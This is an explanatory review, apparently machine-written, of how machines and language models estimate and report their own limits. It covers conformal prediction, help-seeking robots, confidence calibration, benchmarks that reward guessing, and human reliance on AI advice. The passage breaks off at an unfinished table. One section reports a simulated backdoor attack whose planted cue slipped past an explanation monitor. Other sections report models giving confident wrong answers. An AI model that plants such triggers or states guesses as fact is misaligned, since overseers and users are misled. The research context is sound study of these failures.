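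Chow's rule needs probabilities that fall on the correct side of the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the machine in the worked example would answer the hundred cases at 90 per cent confidence and reject the other hundred. But only 75 per cent of those answers are right, so with accurate probabilities it would have rejected all 200 cases. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes of answer.

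Chow returned to the subject in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), which derives a general relation between the error rate and the reject rate. Geist and Wilkinson later measured this relation on real systems in *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters* (1992). They used confidence figures from more than 25 organisations whose software read handprinted digits, and fitted a curve showing how the error rate changed as the software rejected more digits.

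### Conformal prediction

A machine with a reject option gives one answer or none. Conformal prediction instead produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a rate the user chooses, even if the model's confidence scores are poorly calibrated. The most common version has four steps.

1. Hold back some examples. The developer keeps, say, 99 cases with known answers out of the training data.
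2. Score them. The score is 1 minus the confidence that the model gave to the right answer. If the right answer got 0.95, the score is 0.05, and if it got only 0.2, the score is 0.8.
3. Find the quantile. For a 90 per cent target, the developer sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest. In general, with n examples and a permitted failure rate of ε, the score to take is at rank (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Suppose that it is 0.7.
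4. Build the set. For a new case, the machine keeps every answer with a score of 0.7 or less, which means every answer with a confidence of at least 0.3.

If a new case has three possible answers with confidences of 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15, the set contains two of them. If the confidences are 0.92, 0.05 and 0.03, it contains one.

The proof in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) relies on ranks. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 held-out cases, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. In 90 of those places it is no higher than the cut-off, so the set contains the right answer at least 90 per cent of the time. A poor model still meets the target, but its sets are larger. Researchers also call this rate coverage, but here the word means the share of sets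 that contain the right answer, not the share of cases that the machine answers.

The guarantee holds only on average, as *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) stresses, so a system can meet its target while doing poorly in some conditions. Suppose a car spends a tenth of its time in fog. If its prediction sets contain the right answer 98 per cent of the time in clear weather and 18 per cent of the time in fog, they meet a 90 per cent target exactly. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) cites a known result that, without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee 90 per cent coverage in every individual case unless it always lists every possible answer.

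### Robots that ask for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a way for a robot to decide when to ask a person for help. For example, someone might tell a robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal. A language model wrote four possible next steps, and the researchers added a fifth, "an option not listed here". The options were lettered as in a multiple-choice test, and the probability the model gave each letter served as its confidence in that option. Conformal prediction then narrowed the list. If one option remained, the robot carried it out, and if more than one remained, it asked a person to choose.

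The team calibrated the system on 400 examples, which took about an hour and a half to label for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. In longer tasks, each action affects what the robot encounters next, so the cases are no longer independent. The researchers therefore gave each sequence the lowest confidence the model assigned to any correct step, so that the target applied to the entire task.

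The researchers tested the method on two real robots. One sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, which it knew only in part, with a target success rate of 75 per cent. The other handled objects in an office kitchen, with a target of 85 per cent. The researchers compared the method with a simpler one that added options to the set until their raw confidences reached a chosen total. They tuned this total so that both methods had the same planning success in simulation.

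| Task and method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, conformal prediction | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting, simpler method | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | never |
| Kitchen, conformal prediction | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | never |

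Asking for help greatly improved the results, and conformal prediction achieved the same improvement with fewer questions. The sorting robot still asked at least once in 92 per cent of its trials, but the researchers had made the task ambiguous on purpose. They also replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E. The planner still met its target in the kitchen tasks, but it asked for help 86 per cent of the time.

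In the kitchen tests, the plan was right more often than the target required, yet the robot completed only 76 per cent of the tasks. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out the plan, that the text it works from describes the scene correctly, and that the person gives the right answer.

Both language models are long out of date, but researchers have kept building on the method. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops the assumption that the robot can do whatever it plans. The system generates ten candidate movements, predicts the outcome of each and describes the outcomes in words. A model then judges which descriptions fit the instruction, with "none of the above" as a further option. If one movement remains, the robot performs it. If several remain, it asks what the user meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take the controls and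 learns from the correction. The robot can therefore distinguish uncertainty about what the user wants from an inability to do it.

Yuan and colleagues found that the model's raw confidence was too high in exactly the cases where the robot should have asked. The model was told to use the hole on the side of the user's dominant hand. When all ten movements put the block in the right-hand hole, it strongly favoured that hole and did not account for the possibility that the user was left-handed. Having it list the user's possible intentions first reduced the problem. In a task of putting a cup in a bin, people had to intervene in about 6 per cent of the robot's steps with the team's method, compared with 10 per cent when a person watched and intervened at will and 16 per cent when disagreement among several models triggered the request for help. Each task had only 40 trials.

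Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) objected in *ReDAct* that conformal prediction needs a score for every possible action, which takes a lot of computation when an agent has many to choose from, and that the 2023 robot could ask only a person for help. Their agent runs on a small language model and passes a step to a larger one when its uncertainty crosses a threshold. In simulated household tasks and mazes, passing on about 15 per cent of decisions matched the results of using the large model throughout. The uncertainty signal was fairly weak. On 2,411 steps that another model had labelled right or wrong, the best of three measures rated a wrong step as more uncertain than a right one about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers chose the threshold to produce a set number of calls to the large model, so it offers no guarantee about errors.

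### Unfamiliar inputs and changed conditions

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes two reasons for a machine to decline a case. The input may be ambiguous, like a scrawl that could be a 1 or a 7. It may also be unlike anything in the training data, because a sensor has broken, someone is trying to fool the system, or the world has changed. Confidence scores are best at catching ambiguous inputs. They can miss unfamiliar ones, because a classifier has to divide its confidence among the answers it has learned. Software trained only on digits might read a capital B as an 8 with 95 per cent confidence.

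Developers therefore often add a separate filter that rejects any input that differs too much from the training examples. This filter works with any model, but Hendrickx and colleagues note that it shares no information with the model it protects, so it cannot use that model's known mistakes.

Some unfamiliar inputs are still within a machine's competence. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined how the COVID-19 pandemic affected conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of possible answers, on a range of tasks. The sets were meant to contain the right answer 90 per cent of the time. They did so between 83.6 and 99.9 per cent of the time on data like those used for calibration, and between 12 and 100 per cent of the time under the changed conditions. Two standard tests for changed data detected a change on every task, so they could not distinguish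 the tasks on which the method failed badly from those on which it still worked.

Some changes do not show up in individual inputs. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) describes an experiment that changed the mix of diagnoses in a test set by resampling the same images. Each image was as familiar to the model as before, but the guarantee failed because it applies only to the average across all cases. If the prediction sets work well for a common disease and badly for a rare one, an outbreak of the rare disease lowers the overall rate at which they contain the correct diagnosis.

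Calibration, Chow's rule and conformal prediction can all fail at once because each relies on past cases to interpret a confidence figure. In the earlier example, the machine kept every answer with a confidence of at least 0.3. Suppose fog leads the model to give 0.95 to a wrong answer and 0.05 to the right one. The prediction set would contain only the wrong answer, so a robot that asks only when several options remain would act on it. Chow's rule would also accept the answer, because 0.95 is above the threshold of 0.8.

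Recalibration can partly correct for a change in conditions. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, recalibrated with unlabelled data from the new conditions. This limited the loss of coverage on image-recognition tests but produced larger prediction sets. Developers can also collect and label a fresh calibration set, but the machine may make confident mistakes before that set is ready.

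Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), may be an example of a machine failing to recognize its limits on public roads. It relies entirely on cameras to follow the road, and Tesla added a "degradation detection system" meant to detect when their view is poor and warn the driver. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's analysis suggested that a later update to the detection system might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA has not yet determined whether the vehicles have a defect. In March 2026 it moved the investigation to a more detailed stage, which it estimated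 involved about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026).

### The competence envelope

One recent proposal combines a boundary, like that of an operational design domain, with continuous measurement. In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) define a competence envelope as the range of operating conditions in which a model's predictions are reliable and the explanations of them are faithful and stable. Four kinds of stress can push a model out of the envelope: changes in the incoming data, too little training data, tampering, and hardware limits that force the model to run in a reduced form.

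The case for checking explanations rests on a proof about two models that are identical except that one gives heavy weight to a feature that never appears in the test data. Every test of their answers, including calibration and conformal prediction, gives the same result for both. Once the feature appears in use, the model that relies on it makes mistakes. In a constructed example, one model was 82 per cent accurate and the other 41 per cent. Only inspecting how the models reach their answers could have told them apart beforehand. The proof shows that such pairs can exist, but not that they are common.

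Shakhovska and colleagues built a monitor that warns of trouble while a model is in use, without needing the right answers. It combines three measurements: how easily a classifier can tell new data from old, how far the influence of each input feature on the model's decisions has shifted, and how uncertain the model is, as measured by conformal scores. To test the monitor, they trained one model on January 2026 messages from war-reporting Telegram channels to predict which messages people would forward most, then applied it to later months. They trained another on 2019 Reddit posts about climate to predict which posts would be popular, then applied it to the years up to 2023. Error rose from 13 to 35 per cent on Telegram and from 15 to 35 per cent on Reddit. The monitor ranked the periods in roughly the same order as their true error, with rank correlations of 0.60 for Telegram and 0.90 for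 Reddit, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The evidence is weaker than the correlations suggest. The data span six months and seven years, so each correlation is based on only a few points, and the 0.60 could easily be due to chance. The researchers say that a competence signal must give warning before reliability falls, but their test shows only that the monitor rose along with the error, before anyone had labelled the results. That would be useful to an operator, but it is a weaker result than warning of the fall in advance.

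The monitor also worked as a reject option. When the models answered only the 70 per cent of cases with the lowest estimated risk, error fell from 29 to 23 per cent on Telegram and from 32 to 27 per cent on Reddit. When they answered only half, it fell to 19 per cent on Telegram and 23 per cent on Reddit. These error rates are still high, though a post's popularity is hard to predict from its text.

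Some systems combine several kinds of input, as many cars and robots do. When one input failed, giving more weight to the more confident input did no better than simple averaging, because the part of the system reading the damaged input stayed confident even when it was wrong. Weights that also accounted for how far each input had drifted reduced the error from 45 to 31 per cent when the text of Reddit posts was degraded. If the only informative input failed, no weighting helped, and the system's best option was to abstain.

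The check on explanations had mixed results. In a simulated attack, the researchers planted a rare cue in the training messages so that the Telegram model would treat it as a sign of popularity. At full strength, the attack succeeded in 88 per cent of cases, while the model's measured accuracy rose from 73 to 89 per cent. The attack raised the measure of changed explanations from 0.10 to 0.18, but the envelope's limit was 0.20, so the model would still have passed. With a small language model, the check missed a planted phrase completely because the phrase did not appear in the texts used for the check. Even without an attack, the language model's explanations varied so much that the measure stayed at or above the limit.

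## What language models know about their own limits

A language model can fail because it lacks a fact or a skill the task needs, or because the user has left something out. Most research concerns missing facts, since a question with one right answer is easy to mark. Even for these questions, a language model's confidence is hard to measure because it can word the same answer in countless ways, whereas software that reads digits divides its confidence among only ten possible answers.

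### Four ways to get a confidence estimate

The estimate that takes the least computation, almost none beyond producing the answer, comes from token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026), researchers averaged the logarithms of these probabilities over each answer. A right answer scored higher than a wrong one in 73 to 86 per cent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50 per cent. This held even for a very small model. The estimate requires access to the probabilities, which some companies don't provide.

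Token probabilities reflect wording as well as content. If a model splits its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", each answer looks doubtful even though both are right. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by giving Anthropic's models multiple-choice questions with lettered options, so that each answer was a single token. The largest model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, and larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones. Much later research builds on this result.

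The models' calibration depended on the question format. When the researchers replaced the last answer option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely. A robot that asks for help when it selects "an option not listed here" needs a model without this bias.

For open questions, Kadavath and colleagues had a model write an answer, then asked it whether the answer was true or false. They used the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence, a measure they named P(True). This requires one more short query. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually stayed near 50 per cent. With 20 examples it was reasonably calibrated, and answers that scored above 50 per cent were right far more often than the rest. The models still tended to rate their own answers as too plausible.

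A user can also ask any model to state its confidence as a number, but the number may have little to do with how the model behaves. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, told small open models to answer only if their chance of being right exceeded a given threshold, and separately asked how confident they were. The models were only about six percentage points more likely to answer when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. If they had acted on the numbers they gave, the difference would have been 100 points.

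Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times (sampling) and see whether the answers agree. In May 2025, OpenAI researcher Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains that a model that lacks a fact often gives incompatible answers like these. A measure called semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning, so that "3 July" and "the third of July" count as one, and rises as the answers spread over more groups.

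Generating ten samples takes roughly ten times as much compute as generating one. Sampling also misses any mistake that the model makes consistently. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that semantic entropy targets arbitrary errors, but models can also reproduce familiar human misconceptions. A model that has learned a popular myth may repeat it in all ten samples.

The remaining method uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Kadavath and colleagues added an output to a model and trained it to predict, before the model answered a question, whether the answer would be right. They had the model answer each trivia question 30 times and used the share of right answers as the training target. They called the resulting estimate P(IK), for "I know". About 86 per cent of the time, it was higher for a trivia question the model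 could usually answer than for one it could not. It also rose when the prompt included a document relevant to the question.

This method needs access to the model's internals and a large set of answers marked right or wrong, and it is unreliable on unfamiliar tasks. After training on trivia alone, P(IK) scored only 61 per cent at predicting whether the model could supply the last word of a passage. Kadavath and colleagues also worried that it might have learned which questions are hard in general rather than which ones this model could answer. They compared two equally capable models trained on different text, and each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. The effect was small, so P(IK) probably measures both general difficulty and what the particular model can answer.

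Researchers disagree about whether a model's activations contain much information that its words do not. Work from 2025 that Moon cites found that activations contain extra information about errors. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) answers "Mostly Not" in its full title.

### What later training does to confidence

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then often use reinforcement learning to make the kinds of answer that people rate highly more likely. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's charts of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The probabilities GPT-4 gave its answers matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and much less closely afterwards.

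Kadavath and colleagues had seen the same pattern but largely removed it on three different tests by raising the temperature, a setting that evens out the probabilities, to 2.5. Changing the temperature never alters which option ranks highest, so the training had mostly exaggerated those models' confidence without destroying the information in it. The researchers warned that more intensive training might do damage that a temperature change could not repair.

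Moon's results suggest that the problem persists in newer open models. Moon compared successive training stages of four model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). After the models were trained on preferences between answers, the gap between their confidence and accuracy on multiple-choice questions was about nine percentage points wider than at the previous stage.

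Longer reasoning helps when a model can work out the answer. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. But reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as a stranger's birthday. Four leading reasoning models that Kalai's team tested in February 2026 were still badly overconfident on obscure facts, though the test did not compare them with versions that reasoned less.

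### Why tests reward guessing

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines a hallucination as a confident answer that isn't true. Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations to two stages of a model's development. In the first stage, initial training on text, a model can learn spelling because it follows regular patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the researchers expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Their argument extends a result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

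A well-calibrated model can still hallucinate. A model that gives each of 365 dates an equal probability is perfectly calibrated about a birthday it doesn't know, but any date it gives is almost certainly wrong. To avoid the error, it has to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common view that hallucinations are inevitable. A program would never hallucinate if it answered questions using a fixed database and a calculator and declined all others.

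They blame the second stage on testing. Most benchmarks, the standard tests by which developers compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing scores better on average than abstaining. Developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by these scores. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks that the team examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but its marking scheme could still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained factual errors.

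The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold chosen by the tester. If the model's chance of being right is p, then:

expected points from guessing = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero only when the model's confidence, p, is greater than the threshold, t. At t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). A model that is 80 per cent confident would gain 0.2 points on average by answering, since 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. At 70 per cent confidence, it would lose 0.2 points on average and should abstain. Most benchmarks ordinarily use the equivalent of t = 0, with no penalty for wrong answers.

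The arithmetic matches Chow's reject rule, with t in place of 1 − c. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a single model can adapt and score best under any penalty. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model scores best under a heavy penalty and a bolder one under a light penalty, and developers can keep arguing over which penalty is fair.

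The team published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in 2026. It compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6 per cent correctly and GPT-5-mini 16.0 per cent. But o4-mini was wrong on 76.8 per cent and GPT-5-mini on 20.8 per cent, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of the questions it did not get right. With a penalty of one point for each wrong answer, the scores per hundred questions would be −56.2 for o4-mini and −4.8 for GPT-5-mini. When both models were instructed never to abstain, GPT-5-mini came out slightly ahead, at 21.8 per cent to 20.2, so o4-mini's earlier lead in accuracy had come from guessing.

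A second experiment tested whether ordinary scoring discourages improvements. The researchers had a model answer each question twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. With GPT-5, this check reduced accuracy from 49 to 42 per cent, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Under a one-point penalty that the questions did not mention, the check raised the average score from 0.05 to 0.28 points. When the questions stated the penalty, the score rose from 0.18 to 0.30. The other three models, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, showed the same pattern.

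At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to decline every question.

### Objections and uptake

The *Nature* paper concedes that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a model could follow the rule in tests and still guess in ordinary use. The right threshold also depends on the stakes, and a fixed penalty can't teach a model to tell high stakes from low ones. For example, a wrong capacity limit for a lift usually does more harm than a wrong expansion of an acronym.

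Moon raises the more basic problem that a model may abstain more often without following the rule. At t = 0.75, the twelve model versions in the study abstained on 20 per cent of questions on average. When a line in the prompt told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the average rose to 91 per cent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have produced more abstentions, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points.

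Without the line, some models declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one, which makes no sense if their confidence is fixed. The worst model did this on 40 per cent of the questions. Moon then told the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct, so they no longer had to estimate it themselves. They still barely took the threshold into account, so poor confidence estimates cannot be the whole explanation.

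These models were small. The four leading models in the *Nature* experiment did abstain more as the threshold rose, but larger models can also misapply a threshold. In a 2026 experiment cited by Moon, GPT-4o was told to use a threshold of 10 per cent and abstained on 47 per cent of questions.

Alternatively, a program outside the model can apply the threshold, withholding any answer whose recalibrated P(True) is too low. Raising the threshold then can never increase the number of answers. But like every method that interprets confidence by past cases, this filter can be unreliable on new ones. When Moon calibrated it on one set of trivia questions and used it on another, it did worse at t = 0.75 than the prompt that offered "I abstain".

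Some developers and testers have adopted penalties for wrong answers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) reports a "net score" that adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, equivalent to t = 0.5. *I-CALM* (2026) applies the idea outside benchmarks by stating payoffs in the prompts of models already in use. Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult general benchmark, instead reports calibration error alongside accuracy, but Kalai and colleagues object that a model could get a perfect calibration score by answering every question wrongly and stating zero confidence each time.

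### How the newest models score

The most recent results come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources. Its main index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model that always abstains scores zero. The leading models scored only slightly above zero when Artificial Analysis (2025), the testing company behind the benchmark, launched it in November 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes it among its measures of factuality.

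Scores have risen quickly since. Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro first in the spring of 2026, with a score of 33, and GPT-6 Astra first by the autumn, with 44. The company changed the set of questions in October, so later scores are not comparable with these. It ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first on the current version, with 67.

Subtracting the index from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers. The remainder consists mostly of questions that the model declined.

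| Model | Questions | Right | Wrong | Remainder | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | before October 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | before October 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | current | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 |

The table shows that the newer models have much more knowledge than restraint. Of every 21 questions that Fable 5.2 did not get right, it answered about 12 wrongly. With a penalty of three points per wrong answer, the same answers would score 79 − 36 = 43. With a nine-point penalty they would score −29, which is worse than the zero the model would get for answering nothing, although it might have abstained more if it had been told the penalty.

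Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which counts wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not get right. The rate is misleading by itself because a model can score well by declining to answer. Before the October change, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1 per cent. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate on the current version.

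### Predicting success at a task

Knowing whether one can complete a task is different from knowing a fact, because a task may require many steps to go right. Kadavath and colleagues tested P(IK) on programming and mathematics as well as trivia. After training on trivia alone, it distinguished the Python problems that the model could solve from those it could not about 69 per cent of the time, and did the same for school mathematics problems 62 per cent of the time.

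Training on a wider mix of tasks, including programming and arithmetic but not the school problems, raised the mathematics figure to 75 per cent. It also made the model overconfident about the mathematics problems, where it had been underconfident before. A developer therefore can't assume that a correction learned on one kind of work will suit another.

AI agents are a harder case because they act over many steps. *From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents built on two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B. In the main test, the agents wrote code to operate simulated apps. The researchers calculated 14 measures of uncertainty at each step, nearly all from token probabilities. They left out repeated sampling because it would have required several extra generations per step.

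Combined, the 14 measures ranked a failed run as more uncertain than a successful one about 73 per cent of the time for Gemma and 71 per cent for Qwen. These rates are close to the 71 per cent the ReDAct team found for single steps, and they leave many failures undetected. Li and colleagues used completed runs, so their figures show how well uncertainty identifies a failure afterwards. Predicting a failure before the agent starts is probably harder.

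P(True) works well for trivia, but it was among the weakest predictors of failure for Gemma and did slightly worse than chance for Qwen. It was also a poor predictor of the steps at which outside help would improve the result, though it was more consistent than the other signals. An agent that estimates only its chance of failing may therefore ask for help when help wouldn't improve the result.

### When the user has left something out

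Some questions cannot be answered from the information given, however much the model knows. In one question from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, a Christian and a Muslim were seen running from a bombing, and the model must say who probably planted the bomb. The right response is that nobody can tell. AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark, also tests whether models abstain on unanswerable questions. AA-Omniscience measures a different ability, since a model that knew enough could answer all of its questions.

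More often, the question has an answer that depends on what the user meant. Kalai and colleagues give the example of someone who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles. Their theory leaves out such cases because the mistake can't be detected from the question and answer alone.

Confidence estimates can also miss a misunderstanding. If a model always takes "phone" to mean a mobile, ten samples will agree, and P(True) may be high because the answer is true of mobiles. The robot that overlooked left-handed users made the same kind of error. Listing the user's possible intentions first helped the robot and could also help a language model notice that "phone" has two meanings, but conversation allows far more misunderstandings than a handful of physical tasks.

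A model that notices the ambiguity can ask which kind of phone the user means. Benchmarks that mark answers only as right or wrong give that question no more credit than a wrong answer, so they reward guessing what people want as well as guessing facts.

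## How machines tell people about their limits

The Royal Majesty's navigation system reported its problem, but in a form that was easy to miss. Designers can convey a machine's estimate of its own competence through numbers, words, explanations, displays, sounds or vibrations. They can also describe the machine's limits before anyone uses it.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following the machine when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Overall accuracy combines the two errors. If a machine is right in 75 per cent of cases, someone who accepts all its advice without judging any of the cases will also be right in 75 per cent.

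Questionnaires about trust are also inconclusive, because people may report high trust in a system that merely tends to agree with them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance by what people did. In 20 of them, participants answered first, then saw the machine's advice and could change their answer. The first answer shows whether someone who agrees with correct advice had already reached the same conclusion alone.

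Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use the first answer to define two rates. They count only the cases in which either the person or the machine starts out right, but not both:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the person was wrong and the advice right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ cases where the person was right and the advice wrong

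Suppose a doctor misreads 20 scans that the machine reads correctly, and switches to the machine's answer on 12 of them, or 60 per cent. The doctor also reads 10 scans correctly that the machine gets wrong, and keeps the right answer on 7, or 70 per cent. If a new display raises the first rate to 80 per cent and lowers the second to 50, the doctor corrects four more mistakes and makes two new ones. Overall accuracy goes up, although the doctor has become worse at resisting the machine's errors.

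### Numbers and hedges

A percentage is the most direct way to state confidence. In a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy, 72 people used a model's predictions to judge whether individuals earned more than $50,000 a year. People who saw the model's confidence followed its predictions more when confidence was high and less when it was low, but their decisions were no more accurate, probably because they knew too little that the model didn't. Other results are mixed. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which numerical confidence improved people's performance at classifying sentiment and answering questions, but Raees and Papangelis include displays of the machine's uncertainty among the measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance.

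A percentage also passes on any error in the model's own estimate. Moore (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that current models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. The percentage is therefore most inflated on hard tasks, where users have the greatest need for a warning.

Many people find words more intuitive than probabilities, but small differences in wording can have large effects. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4 per cent of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 per cent with "I'm pretty sure it's", 84 per cent with "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96 per cent with "I am certain it's". A developer might treat the two middle phrases as synonyms. The rates are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so they are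 rough.

Kim and colleagues tested hedges on 404 people, who each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI help. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four of the eight. For one of these groups, half of the engine's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for another, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

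When the engine was wrong and did not hedge, people gave the right answer 33 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for people with no AI. First-person hedges raised accuracy over all eight questions from 64 to 73 per cent, close to the 74 per cent scored by people with no AI. Impersonal hedges raised it to 68 per cent, a gain that could be due to chance.

The first-person hedge raised accuracy from 44 to 52 per cent when the engine was wrong, but lowered it from 92 to 89 per cent when the engine was right. The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no indication of whether the answer was right. Hedges that appeared mainly on doubtful answers should do better, though this experiment did not test that.

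About 21 per cent of people who saw first-person hedges attributed the doubt to the system's limitations, compared with 7 per cent of those who saw impersonal ones. The latter group more often blamed the question or conflicting information. A machine that reaches the limit of its competence should make clear that the limit is its own. The commercial drawback is that first-person hedges lowered people's desire to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. Microsoft, where most of the researchers worked, recommends such hedges in its design guidance but warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and need testing with actual users.

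### What readers infer from an answer

A language model's internal confidence can be fairly informative without ever reaching the reader. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information is lost. They had 301 people each read 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, with the model's explanations, and estimate the chance that each answer was right. They compared these estimates with the models' own confidence, which they calculated from token probabilities and did not show to participants.

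In the first experiment, 122 people read explanations in the models' usual style. The models' confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one in 75 to 78 per cent of comparisons. The readers' estimates were higher for the right answer in only 59 to 60 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Readers also overestimated how reliable the answers to multiple-choice questions were.

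In the second experiment, the researchers varied the stated confidence and the length of the explanations for the other 179 people. Readers sensibly gave lower estimates after "I am not sure" than after "I am sure". But they also gave higher estimates after longer explanations, even though the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54 per cent of the time with long explanations and 57 per cent with a bare statement of about nine words, a difference too small to matter.

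Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In those cases, readers' estimates were closer to the models' actual accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This was only a reanalysis of existing responses, but it suggests a simple remedy of making the model's wording reflect its existing confidence.

The remedy did not improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, so they needed somewhere to check the model's answers as well as a reason to doubt them. When they replaced a model's answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 per cent of those questions.

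### Why explanations persuade people of wrong answers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations help people recognize wrong answers. In the experiment, 308 people answered difficult questions using a fictional language model called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right and whether it came with an explanation, links to sources, or both.

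| Theta's answer came with | People agreed when it was right | People agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
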